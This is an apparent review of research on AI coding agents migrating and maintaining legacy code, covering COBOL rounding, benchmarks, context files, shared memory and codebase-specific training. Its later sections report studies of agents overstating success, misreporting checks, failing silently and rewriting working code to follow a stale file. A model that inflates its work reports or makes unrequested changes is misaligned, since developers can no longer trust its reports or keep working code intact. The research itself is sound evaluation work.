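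so the part after the whole cents is always some number of eightieths, from 0 to 79. COBOL drops it. Python adds a cent whenever it is 40 eightieths or more, which is half of the 80 possibilities. If the bank has two million accounts and their balances are spread evenly over these cases, one million customers receive an extra cent. The bank pays out $10,000 too much each time it posts interest, or $120,000 a year if it does so monthly.

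Many reasonable checks would miss this. A test with a balance of 1,200.00 gives exactly 45.00 in both versions, and a test that allows a one-cent difference always passes. If the average account earns about as much as this one, total interest is around $92.6 million, so a check that accepts totals within 0.1% would not detect the extra $10,000. But if the bank runs both programs on the same accounts and compares every amount to the cent, half of the accounts will differ on the first run.

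Even a mathematical proof that two programs are equivalent can miss differences between them. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL to Python by fixed rules, then uses a solver to prove that both versions give the same results. Blain checked 49 programs by other people, all of which an August 2026 version of the tool had "proved" equivalent, against the output of a real COBOL compiler. In 24 of them, at least one value differed. The main cause was truncation, which the proof did not account for because it treated COBOL numbers as if they could hold unlimited decimals. Blain has a financial interest in the tool, which makes this unfavourable result easier to believe.

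### Comparing the old system's output with the new one's

When a migration is supposed to preserve behaviour, the old system can serve as the test oracle. The team feeds the same inputs to both systems, records the outputs and database changes, and investigates every difference. This works even when nobody can explain the old rules, but it only covers the inputs the team tries. Blain gives a hand-written example in which a translation replaces "less than or equal to" with "less than" in a table of tax brackets. Someone earning exactly $191,950 then pays tax at 32% instead of 24%, or $15,356 more. Testing with last month's real data would reveal the truncation error immediately, but would reveal this one only if the data included an income exactly on a boundary.

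Entin, Gu and colleagues used this method in *SEDCoT* (2026) to grade translations of 319 short COBOL programs into C. They made about 500 variants of each program's sample input by shuffling values, changing spaces, cutting text short and inserting unprintable characters. Four small, older models produced code that compiled for 86% to 99% of the programs, but on average it matched the original on only 29% to 39% of the inputs. Some mismatches would never matter in practice, since many of the inputs were deliberately malformed. The tests could also have missed errors, because even 500 inputs per program exercised only 53% of the branches (the alternative paths after each condition).

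The researchers then gave the models failing inputs and asked them to repair the code. Inputs from symbolic execution, a method that works out which values lead down each path through the code, helped more than inputs suggested by a language model. GPT-4o-mini's translations matched on 66.3% of the test inputs after repair with symbolic inputs, compared with 54.7% after repair with suggested inputs, although the suggested inputs covered slightly more of the code. The symbolic inputs included more odd and extreme values. Combining both kinds raised the score to 71.8%.

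The old system can be difficult to run. Blain could compare only 49 of 113 programs from start to finish, because many of the others lacked input files, needed another program to call them, or didn't compile on their own. The old output may also contain mistakes, so someone who knows the business has to decide whether each difference is a fault in the new system or a correction of the old one.

If a full comparison is impossible, a team can check selected parts of the code. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) describes IBM's automatic checks on its own translation tool. One check confirms that each call to another part of the COBOL program has a matching call in the Java version. This can reveal a missing step but would not detect a one-cent rounding error.

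### Twelve features moved from Visual Basic to C#

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a real system. The system manages shopping malls and has been in use for over two decades. Its owner wanted to move it from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to C#. The researchers chose 12 features totalling 35,970 lines of code, ranging from a simple list of colours to a purchasing workflow with several levels of approval.

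Before the migration, the engineer who maintains the system listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations from the old code. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, then migrated each feature in a single session. It had the old source code, a template for the new project and context files that described both. It could revise its own work, but nobody gave it feedback. Afterwards the engineer ran both versions through the same scenarios and compared the records they saved. For each rule, he checked whether the new code rejected the same inputs, followed the same approval steps and made the same calculations. A second engineer independently judged the 160 rules and agreed on 149.

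| Complexity | Features | Rules kept | Database operations kept | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 33 of 40 | 35 of 35 | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 52 of 61 | 50 of 65 | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 25 of 59 | 36 of 71 | $10.23 |

Overall, the agent kept 231 of the 331 items, or 70%. The two complex features account for 69 of the 100 failures. The 47% figure is a rough guide at best because it comes from only those two features.

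In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent left something out, and in the other six it implemented something incorrectly. The largest group, 42, came from supporting functions such as data imports, reports and e-mail notifications. Incomplete and unconnected code also accounted for most of the credit agents lost on Alibaba's feature requests. Here, however, the agent had the complete old feature to copy from, so missing information can't explain most of the failures.

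Some omissions were serious. When a purchase needed approval, the old system could e-mail the approvers and hold the request until they acted. The new version saved the request as open and e-mailed nobody, so it no longer needed their approval. In another feature, the agent left out a check for an existing record, so the new code created duplicates instead of updating the record. The agent also wrote a check that each mobile device had a unique number but never connected the check to the screens that add or change devices. Someone who searched the new code for that rule would find it and might reasonably think it worked.

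The location of a rule mattered as much as the size of the feature. Proposal negotiation has 4,158 lines and kept 11 of its 12 rules, most of which were in well-organised classes. Brand management has 926 lines and kept 4 of 6. One of the two lost rules, a filter that hid invalid brands, was in the code for a screen rather than with the main logic. Old systems often have rules in such places because someone once needed a quick fix.

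The 12 sessions took 59 minutes in total and cost $50.29 at Anthropic's prices. These figures exclude the time the engineer spent listing 331 items, checking them and repairing the failures, which probably cost far more. A company would normally let the agent try again after a review, and a newer model would probably miss less. But the agent can only repair omissions that someone has noticed, and the engineer in this study noticed them because he had made the list first.

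### Making realistic COBOL for tests

Better benchmarks would need realistic COBOL, which is hard to get because the companies that own it rarely publish it. Public collections contain exercises and small scripts, with few of the copybooks, indexed files and decades of patches found in production. For *Spec2COBOLRot*, Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher (2026) had access to 14 real payroll programs from the consulting company Sopra Steria. The median program had 4,660 lines and about 96 `GO TO` statements, which jump to another part of the program and make its logic hard to follow. The largest had 28,387 lines and 1,678 such jumps.

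The method generates artificial programs that resemble the real ones. An agent using GPT-5.4 first writes a clean program from an expert-approved specification. It then makes the program messier using 26 patterns from the real code, such as tangled jumps and unused variables. After each round, software measures the program's size and complexity. The agent stops when these measurements fall within the range of the real programs, or after five rounds. Because the clean version shows what the messy one should do, a benchmark could use it to check whether an agent has understood or translated the messy code correctly.

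All the programs compiled, but at the smallest size the messy version produced the same output files as the clean one in only 5 of 9 runs. The other four can't serve as benchmarks without repair. They are also useful evidence about the agent, which was supposed to restructure the code without changing its behaviour and failed almost half the time. The method compared outputs only at the end, so the agent had no chance to correct itself. The researchers think a check after every round would help.

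Experts with decades of experience thought the results were still too clean. The programs had no copybooks, and every `IF` ended with an explicit marker, whereas real programmers often end it with a full stop, which is easy to misplace. The agent reached the larger sizes by repeating near-identical paragraphs. A benchmark made this way would probably be easier than real legacy code of the same length.

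### Vendors' claims and measured results

Rosenbaum writes in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* that an Anthropic blog post about using Claude Code to understand COBOL "wiped $40 billion off IBM's market cap". Rosenbaum co-founded Swimm, which sells tools for understanding old code, and argues that capturing most of the business rules is not enough. IBM makes a similar case for its own product, warning that a general model may give different answers to the same question on different days. Both arguments are plausible, but Swimm and IBM benefit if customers distrust general-purpose agents.

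Factory, a company that sells a coding agent, publishes *Legacy Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in COBOL, Fortran, assembly and other old languages. It lists pass rates from 16.9% to 42.5% as of April. Factory's own agent, running GPT-5.3 Codex, ranks first, about 3 points ahead of OpenAI's harness with the same model. Results vary widely by language, so a good result in one old language is weak evidence about another. Factory reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 54.2% of the Java 7 tasks and 18.1% of the COBOL tasks. GLM-5 passed 67% of the Fortran migrations but fixed none of the bugs in assembly code.

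Claude Opus 4.6's COBOL score is far below the roughly 90% that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved on the NIST programs. The tasks differ too much to compare the models, but a vendor could truthfully quote either number as a result on COBOL. In Blain's test of Claude Opus 4.7, the results depended heavily on the choice of programs. The model wrote each translation in one attempt. The solver confirmed 98% of the translations of simple programs that Blain had written or generated, but only 43% of the translations of 94 programs by other people. It found errors in 32% of that second group and could not decide the rest. The solver's mistake about truncation makes these numbers inexact, but is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

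The shopping mall study is closer to an independent measurement of real migration work. The company that supported it owns the old system and had a practical reason to find out what the agent had lost. The study also shows why the number of lines migrated is a poor measure of success. Mistral advertises that it helped an energy company move 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++. Counted the same way, Claude Code migrated almost 36,000 lines of Visual Basic in an hour in the study, but it lost 30% of the listed rules and database operations.

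## Experiments that supply local knowledge

If agents do worse on private code because they lack local knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help. Researchers have tried better search, context files, a shared memory of past work, and further training on the codebase. Each method has helped in at least one experiment, but most gains are below 10 percentage points. The main controlled tests of context files found no clear gain in resolve rates. Nearly all of this work used public repositories, so it doesn't show how much of the performance gap between public and private code these methods would close.

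### Search and retrieval

An agent's basic search tool is grep, a command that lists every line containing a given piece of text. Some harnesses add an index that finds code by meaning, or a graph of which functions call which. *ContextBench* (2026) tests whether agents find the code they need on 1,136 tasks from 66 public repositories in eight languages. For each task, experts started from the human fix and marked the other code a programmer would have to read. They usually checked their selection by giving only that code to a model such as GPT-5 and seeing whether any of several attempts passed the tests. A second expert then removed anything unnecessary.

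GPT-5 attempted 500 of these tasks in five harnesses. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, searches with ordinary shell commands. It retrieved 61% of the lines the experts had marked, and 30% of the lines it retrieved were marked. None of the four more elaborate harnesses found a larger share of the marked lines. One of them, which has a graph of the repository, resolved the most tasks, 51.2% compared with 47.2% for mini-swe-agent, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

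Before submitting a patch, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential, and agents often left out relevant code they had already read. The drop from relevant code read to relevant code listed was 18% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, which also resolved the fewest tasks. The measure is rough, because an agent can use code without listing it, and all four models are old. Still, a better search tool can't help if an agent ignores relevant code it has read, such as a validation rule.

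In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 public tasks, using the same harness with and without an index. The agent resolved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it. A relevant file was among the first five it reached 84.5% of the time with the index and 44.3% without. But a separate agent that relied on grep reached a relevant file that early 75.3% of the time, and its resolve rate of 45.3% was not clearly different from the indexed agent's. Much of the index's benefit may therefore have come from compensating for the harness's poor ordinary search. The researchers were testing their own company's product.

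Elaborate search can do worse than grep. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), an agent that searched a graph of the code scored 23.7 points lower than a grep-based agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 public tasks. The paper's own method keeps grep and adds short code comments that name related functions and files.

The size of the codebase may explain some of this disagreement. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* reports on 1,281 runs in more than 40 large public repositories. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding search tools lowered the average score by 0.08 in codebases of under 400,000 lines and raised it by 0.26 in those with 400,000 to 2 million lines. One agent without the tools spent over an hour and a half following references through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and produced nothing. With the tools, it finished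 the same task in 89 seconds. Sourcegraph sells code search and presumably chose a striking example, but the pattern is plausible because searching for a common word like "allocate" returns many more irrelevant matches in a large codebase. ByteDance's private repository would fall just inside the range where the tools helped.

### Context files

A context file gives an agent information that it would otherwise have to search for. The main controlled test is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which used 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent had generated. The developers' files raised the resolve rate by 2.4 points on average and the generated files lowered it by 2 points, but neither change was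 statistically significant. The generated files increased the cost by 23% on average, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. Repository overviews didn't get them to the right files in fewer steps, probably because an agent can list the directories itself.

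Two features of the experiment could hide a benefit that context files would have for companies. Models already know the usual Python tools, so a file that explains them adds little. The researchers also had a model rewrite each task description to include a precise specification, because many of the originals were too vague to test. Those specifications may have supplied some of the local knowledge that a context file would otherwise provide.

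Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result. With the full context file in its prompt, Claude Code passed 55.6% of attempts, up from 53.3%, while Codex fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment had only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that a test of that size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

The failed attempts are more informative. Khatri examined those that came close to passing and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not facts about the repository. In one, the agent retried a request after its login token had expired instead of renewing the token beforehand, which was the correct solution. Khatri's conclusion is debatable, because a team could have written "renew tokens before they expire" in its context file. Nothing in the real file turned this failure into a success.

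In another project's file, a one-line warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes did make a difference. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This comes from only five tasks, and the resolve rate didn't improve. But it shows the value of writing down facts that apply to most tasks and take an agent a long time to discover. Nearly every task in that project requires testing, and without the warning an agent learns how slow the suite is only by waiting for it.

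*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies that found benefits. Lulla and colleagues tested an agent on 124 changes to public projects and found that it finished faster and wrote less when a context file was present. Shepard and Albrecht repeatedly refined their files by testing them on artificial bugs, and agents with the refined files resolved more tasks. At Meta, context files helped only in the harness that lacked tools to find the same information. At Microsoft, examples in the prompt recovered part of the loss on private C++ code. In these cases too, the extra text seems to have helped most when it contained something the model needed and could not easily get otherwise.

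### When the file is out of date

A context file can become wrong when the code changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that Treude and Baltes checked 356 repositories and found references to outdated code in the context files of 23.0% of them. Companies may not keep their files any more up to date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools.

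Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages while every module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working code to match the file, which broke existing tests in 17 cases.

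The likely reason is that the harness presents a context file to the model as an instruction, but presents code as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. Xu and Wu tested this explanation by adding a sentence to the user's instructions saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

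This fix suits a project whose file is out of date, which was the only case they tested. In a legacy system, the file may instead describe a new standard that the team is slowly introducing while most of the code still follows the old one. The same sentence would then be an instruction to keep writing code in the old style.

In results from Mohammadi and colleagues, which Mehtiyev and colleagues summarise, agents made the preferred choice 100% of the time when the written standard was correct, 33% when there was none, and 0% when it was wrong. If an agent is given a doubtful rule, the chance that it makes the preferred choice is therefore the chance that the rule is correct. By this rough comparison, a rule is worth including if it is more likely than about one in three to be correct. That threshold is too low for rules about money or security, where a wrong choice can do far more harm than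 a right one does good. A wrong rule also affects every session until someone corrects it.

Stale commands do less damage than stale conventions, but the damage is easier to miss. Mehtiyev and colleagues compared outdated context-file lines from three real projects with corrected and deleted versions over 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. The command ran no tests, but the agents often combined it with another command in a way that made the harness report success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. The agents usually noticed and recovered, which took about two extra tool calls per run, and they still fixed the bug in nearly every case. None of them corrected the context file, so the next agent would face the same problem.

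Detailed specifications carry a similar risk. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which a document still referred to old data fields after the code had changed. The agent connected a calculation to the old fields, and its code looked correct until testing revealed the error.

### Shared memory of past work

Developers have to write and maintain context files, whereas a shared memory collects what agents learn while they work. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), agents received records of earlier tasks in the same project before attempting a related one. Accurate, well-chosen summaries of these records helped agents resolve more tasks at lower cost, especially when the tasks were harder. Unfiltered or poorly chosen records helped little or made results worse.

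SAP has built such a memory for its own developers. As Dhanyamraju and Raghav describe it, the coding agent writes useful lessons to local files. When it finishes a task, a script looks for changes to those files and asks the developer for permission to share them. Other software rewrites each approved lesson as a question and answer, checks it for passwords, personal data and unsafe code, and compares it with existing memories. Agents elsewhere in the company can then search the collection.

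Users and agents can vote on each memory, and the votes feed into a trust score through

$$B = \frac{vR + mC}{v+m},$$

where $v$ is the number of votes, $R$ is the share that are positive, $C$ is the value assumed before anyone votes and $m$ is the weight given to that assumption. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 10. One positive vote raises $B$ only to 0.55, while 40 votes that are 90% positive raise it to 0.82. This stops a single vote from making a memory look reliable, but it also means that a plausible mistake can circulate for some time before enough people vote against it.

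By July 22, 2026, selected teams had contributed 900 lessons, and 483 of them had produced 1,144 memories. These counts don't measure whether the knowledge helps. SAP was still evaluating its effect on retrieval and on coding tasks, and had not checked whether a high trust score predicts success.

GitHub (2026) reports results for the memory in its Copilot agent. Each memory includes references to the lines of code that support it, and the agent must check those lines before relying on it. For example, a memory might record that three files must contain the same version number and give the location of each. When GitHub planted false memories with irrelevant or invalid references, agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories. The public preview, which GitHub (2026) announced six days later, also deletes memories after 28 days.

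In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. This is the best evidence that shared memory helps in everyday work, although it comes from the company that sells the product. Merging also shows only that a developer accepted the change. A memory that makes new code look more like the rest of the project could raise the merge rate without making the code more correct. The checking method works only for facts that can be confirmed from the code, which excludes lessons such as "the finance team needs this report before 6 a.m."

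### Training a model on one codebase

Further training puts local knowledge into the model's weights, so the knowledge doesn't have to fit in the context window. COBOL-Coder showed that this can work for a rare language. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a single repository.

The method needs no tests, which makes it attractive for old code. A larger "teacher" model receives a randomly chosen function and a vague request to fix some type of problem related to it. It explores the repository, makes a change and writes a description of that change. It then starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce its first patch. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the two patches, the overlap is

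$$r = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1|}.$$

If the first patch changes 20 lines and the second reproduces 12 of them, the overlap $r$ is 0.6. Shen and colleagues kept second attempts with an overlap of at least 0.5, added some of the first attempts, and trained a smaller model on 8,000 records per repository. This cost about $1,300.

They tested it on the SWE-bench Verified tasks from three public projects. The table compares each specialised model with its teacher at two context window sizes.

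| Model and context window | Django | Sympy | Sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, 32,000 tokens | 52.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| Teacher, 32,000 tokens | 51.2% | 48.9% | 43.5% |
| Specialised, 64,000 tokens | 56.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Teacher, 64,000 tokens | 58.6% | 56.0% | 48.9% |

With the smaller window, the specialised models matched a much larger teacher on two of the three projects. Knowledge of the particular repository seems to have contributed, because the same small model trained on 10,000 examples from many repositories scored only 45.6% on Django. With the larger window, the teacher outperformed them on all three projects. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training the small models only on shorter records. Another possible reason is that a model needs less stored knowledge of a codebase when it can read more of it at once.

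The researchers did not test the method on private code. The original model had probably seen all three projects in training, which could make specialisation look either more or less useful than it would be for a company. They also generated training records from five versions of each project, spread over the period that the test tasks cover. Later versions would already contain the fixes for many earlier tasks, so the model could have seen corrected code without being shown the tasks. A company training on its current code would not have this advantage when fixing future bugs.

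A specialised model can run on a company's own computers, which matters if the code must not be sent outside the company. For a company that can use the strongest commercial models, a small specialised one would probably perform worse. It is also harder to keep up to date than a context file. A developer can correct a line in a context file in a minute, but a model keeps using a fact it learned in training until someone retrains it or gives it an instruction that overrides the fact.

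### Requirements that nobody has recorded

All four methods can only pass on knowledge that exists somewhere. The billing system described earlier rounds every invoice line down because of an old ruling. If a fifteen-year-old ticket mentions the ruling, the agent has to find the ticket. If an engineer still remembers the ruling, a sentence in the context file would be enough, or the engineer could explain it to an agent once and a shared memory could store the explanation. Developers at Alibaba clarified most of their feature requests while the original agent was working, so people do supply much of the missing information when they are available.

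If the ticket is gone and the engineer has left, the code shows only that the system rounds down. A better search tool would find the function faster, and a model trained on the codebase might imitate the rounding in new code, but neither would reveal whether the law still requires it. Xu and Wu's instruction to follow existing code might preserve the rule by accident, but it could equally preserve a bug that has overcharged customers for years. Someone with authority over billing has to decide which it is, and an agent can help by raising the question before it changes the code.

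## How often agents fail without signalling it

An agent can raise a question like that only if it notices that something is missing. On public code, agents often fail to notice, or they notice and submit a change anyway. In an evaluation of four models, GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, and 56% of its patches failed the tests. In logs of everyday work, 37% of sampled reports contained a claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Newer models seem much better at asking for missing information than those from early 2026. But nobody has measured whether agents fail silently more often on private code than on public code.

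### Five attempts at each bug

Mehta gave four models the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects. Each model attempted each task five times in the mini-swe-agent harness. If $T$ is the number of silent semantic failures (tasks with five submitted patches that all fail) and $F$ is the number of failing runs on all tasks, the silent semantic failure rate is

$$\frac{5T}{F}.$$

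GPT-5 resolved 44.4% of its 250 runs, which leaves 139 failures. It failed silently on 19 tasks, or 95 runs, so 68% of its failures (95/139) were silent. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs resolved | Silent failures (of 50 tasks) | Silent semantic failure rate | Failing runs that ended with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% | 91% |
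| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% | about 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% | 99% |

A company usually gives a task to an agent once, so the last column is more relevant to it than Mehta's rate. GPT-5 produced a patch in every failed run, whereas Gemini produced none in about 60% of its failed runs, and nobody could mistake those for successes. Gemini submitted patches least often but resolved slightly more runs than GPT-5, although that difference could be due to chance.

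The models often repeated the same mistake. One bug report concerned Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted certain arrays to another type when a user added them to a table. The human fix removed the conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead added a warning and kept the conversion in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way but took only 7 steps.

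Mehta argues that this is typical of silent failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's failed patches for the same task overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. This difference is weak evidence, because any two patches for the same bug tend to touch the same code. On what seems to be the same measure, GPT-5's patches for the same task overlapped by 0.29 across all 50 tasks. The model therefore repeats itself about as much when it is right as when it is wrong, so a company that runs an agent several times can't treat agreement between the runs as a sign of correctness.

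Eight of the tasks went unresolved by every model in every run. Mehta calls such tasks traps, because the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the real fix. Some may instead have faulty tests. At the rate OpenAI's audit found, a sample of 50 would include about eight flawed tasks. If a test rejects correct patches, a model that submits a correct patch every time appears to fail silently.

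These failures left only weak signs in the runs. Shorter runs were more likely to fail silently, but run length explained only about 7% of the variation (a correlation of −0.26). Part of that correlation probably reflects differences between models, since GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 78.5. A simple check for repeated commands caught every task on which Gemini submitted nothing, but those failures are already obvious from the missing patch.

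Two changes to the prompt also had little effect on resolve rates. When Mehta told the agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing, Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its resolve rate was 44.0%, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. An agent that has misread the bug report will probably write a test for the wrong behaviour and then write code that passes it.

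### Bugs that someone has already fixed

Mehta also tested whether agents recognise when there is nothing to fix. For ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the human fix before the agent started and gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find it gone and submit nothing. Each model submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting nothing in 40% of its runs.

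These figures count any non-empty patch, whether or not it did harm, and ten tasks is a small sample. But the result is plausible, because a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified never rewards an agent for leaving the code alone. Old company backlogs contain many reports of bugs that someone has since fixed, as well as complaints about behaviour that is correct for reasons the complaint doesn't mention, like the rounding in the billing system. An agent that assumes every request needs a code change is likely to alter working code in both cases.

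### Failures that developers noticed

Mehta's agents worked alone, but in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents working with developers. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had published their logs. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass discarded nearly half of these because the evidence didn't support them. Human reviewers checked a sample of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of it to be genuine.

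In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't. Only violations of explicit instructions (38.33%) and misread requests (26.95%) were more common. Misreporting made up 26.66% of the episodes in command-line tools and 20.36% in code editors.

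Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes. That growth isn't statistically significant within either kind of tool, so it may partly reflect the increasing use of command-line agents.

In the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after a developer objected in 91.49% and without an objection in 2.99%. The method almost guarantees a low rate of self-correction, because an episode normally enters the data only if a developer objects. Comparing kinds of error is more informative. Agents corrected 20.21% of malformed commands and similar slips themselves, probably because the tool's error message exposes them immediately.

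The same method leaves out every wrong change that no developer noticed. Tang and colleagues found that 90.50% of episodes led only to lost effort and trust, and that just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse, but these figures give little reassurance about the failures that went unnoticed.

### False and unsupported claims in work reports

Checking reports against the agent's records can find problems that no developer raised. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or do not fully support it. To classify such claims, they started with the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had collected. They kept cases in which the developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, and sorted 339 claims into eleven subtypes within four categories. A claim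 can belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work, unhandled conditions, intermediate results taken as proof | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its change to the wrong branch and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantities, actions or check results | An agent reduced a code checker's output to one summary line and reported "All clean" |
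| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unproven causes, wrong rules about a tool | An agent presented a guess about a silent audio player as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source, object or version | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to the previous version |

In most of these examples the agent had done real work, and some of the evidence was genuine. The 225 tests did pass, and the old version was healthy. A developer who glances at the evidence may accept the claim without noticing that the evidence doesn't support it.

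Yang and colleagues then randomly sampled other sessions and took one report from each. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The 37% is not the share of changes that were wrong, because an agent can fix a bug correctly but overstate how thoroughly it checked the fix, or describe a wrong change accurately. In the Astropy task, for example, a report that the agent had added a warning would have been true.

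The data on corrections again cover only problems that somebody noticed. Correcting one took a median of 3 further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and a mean of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each one with the records, guided by the taxonomy. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims. An F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of problems the detector finds), and macro-F1 averages the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

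Based on the published error rates, about 480 of the 2,356 claims in this test, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms, while the simpler method missed about 195 and raised about 78. These results may somewhat overstate FaithDetector's accuracy, because Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could share errors with the detector. FaithDetector also can't catch a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole session, since the report and the records would agree.

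Access to records matters because confident language can mislead a model that reviews the work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents in simulated customer service, where an agent might announce a refund that the database doesn't contain. On airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended with such a false claim. Language models that checked the transcripts for these claims scored at most 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

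On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. Other differences between the tasks may contribute to this gap, but it suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. Advani also examined coding agents that operate everyday apps. When these agents recorded a status for a failed run, they reported success 75.8% of the time, but their models were as old as GPT-4o.

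More recent models may report more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card of June 2026, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same system card reviews 886 sessions inside Anthropic and describes a model that skipped easy checks and presented guesses as facts. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, found in October that the coding agents still delivered programs that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished work when their own records showed otherwise.

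### Whether agents ask about missing information

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in a request. They took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from another benchmark, and people introduced three to five gaps into each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two conflicting instructions. The agent could ask questions through a tool named `ask_human`, which used another language model to compare each question with a list of the gaps. The tool returned the missing information if the question matched a gap, and "irrelevant question" if it didn't.

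To keep the test fair, models could solve at most 5% of the tasks without the tool, so guessing rarely worked, and at least one model had to solve most of the tasks when given all the information. The table gives the results on the software tasks, where a model had three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap |
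|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The share of tasks solved understates how well the agents did, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. But all four models missed well over half of the individual gaps. Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a score called Ask-F1, so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores 14.5%.

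The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted a solution anyway. A harness that showed such reasoning to the developer could make some of these silent failures detectable.

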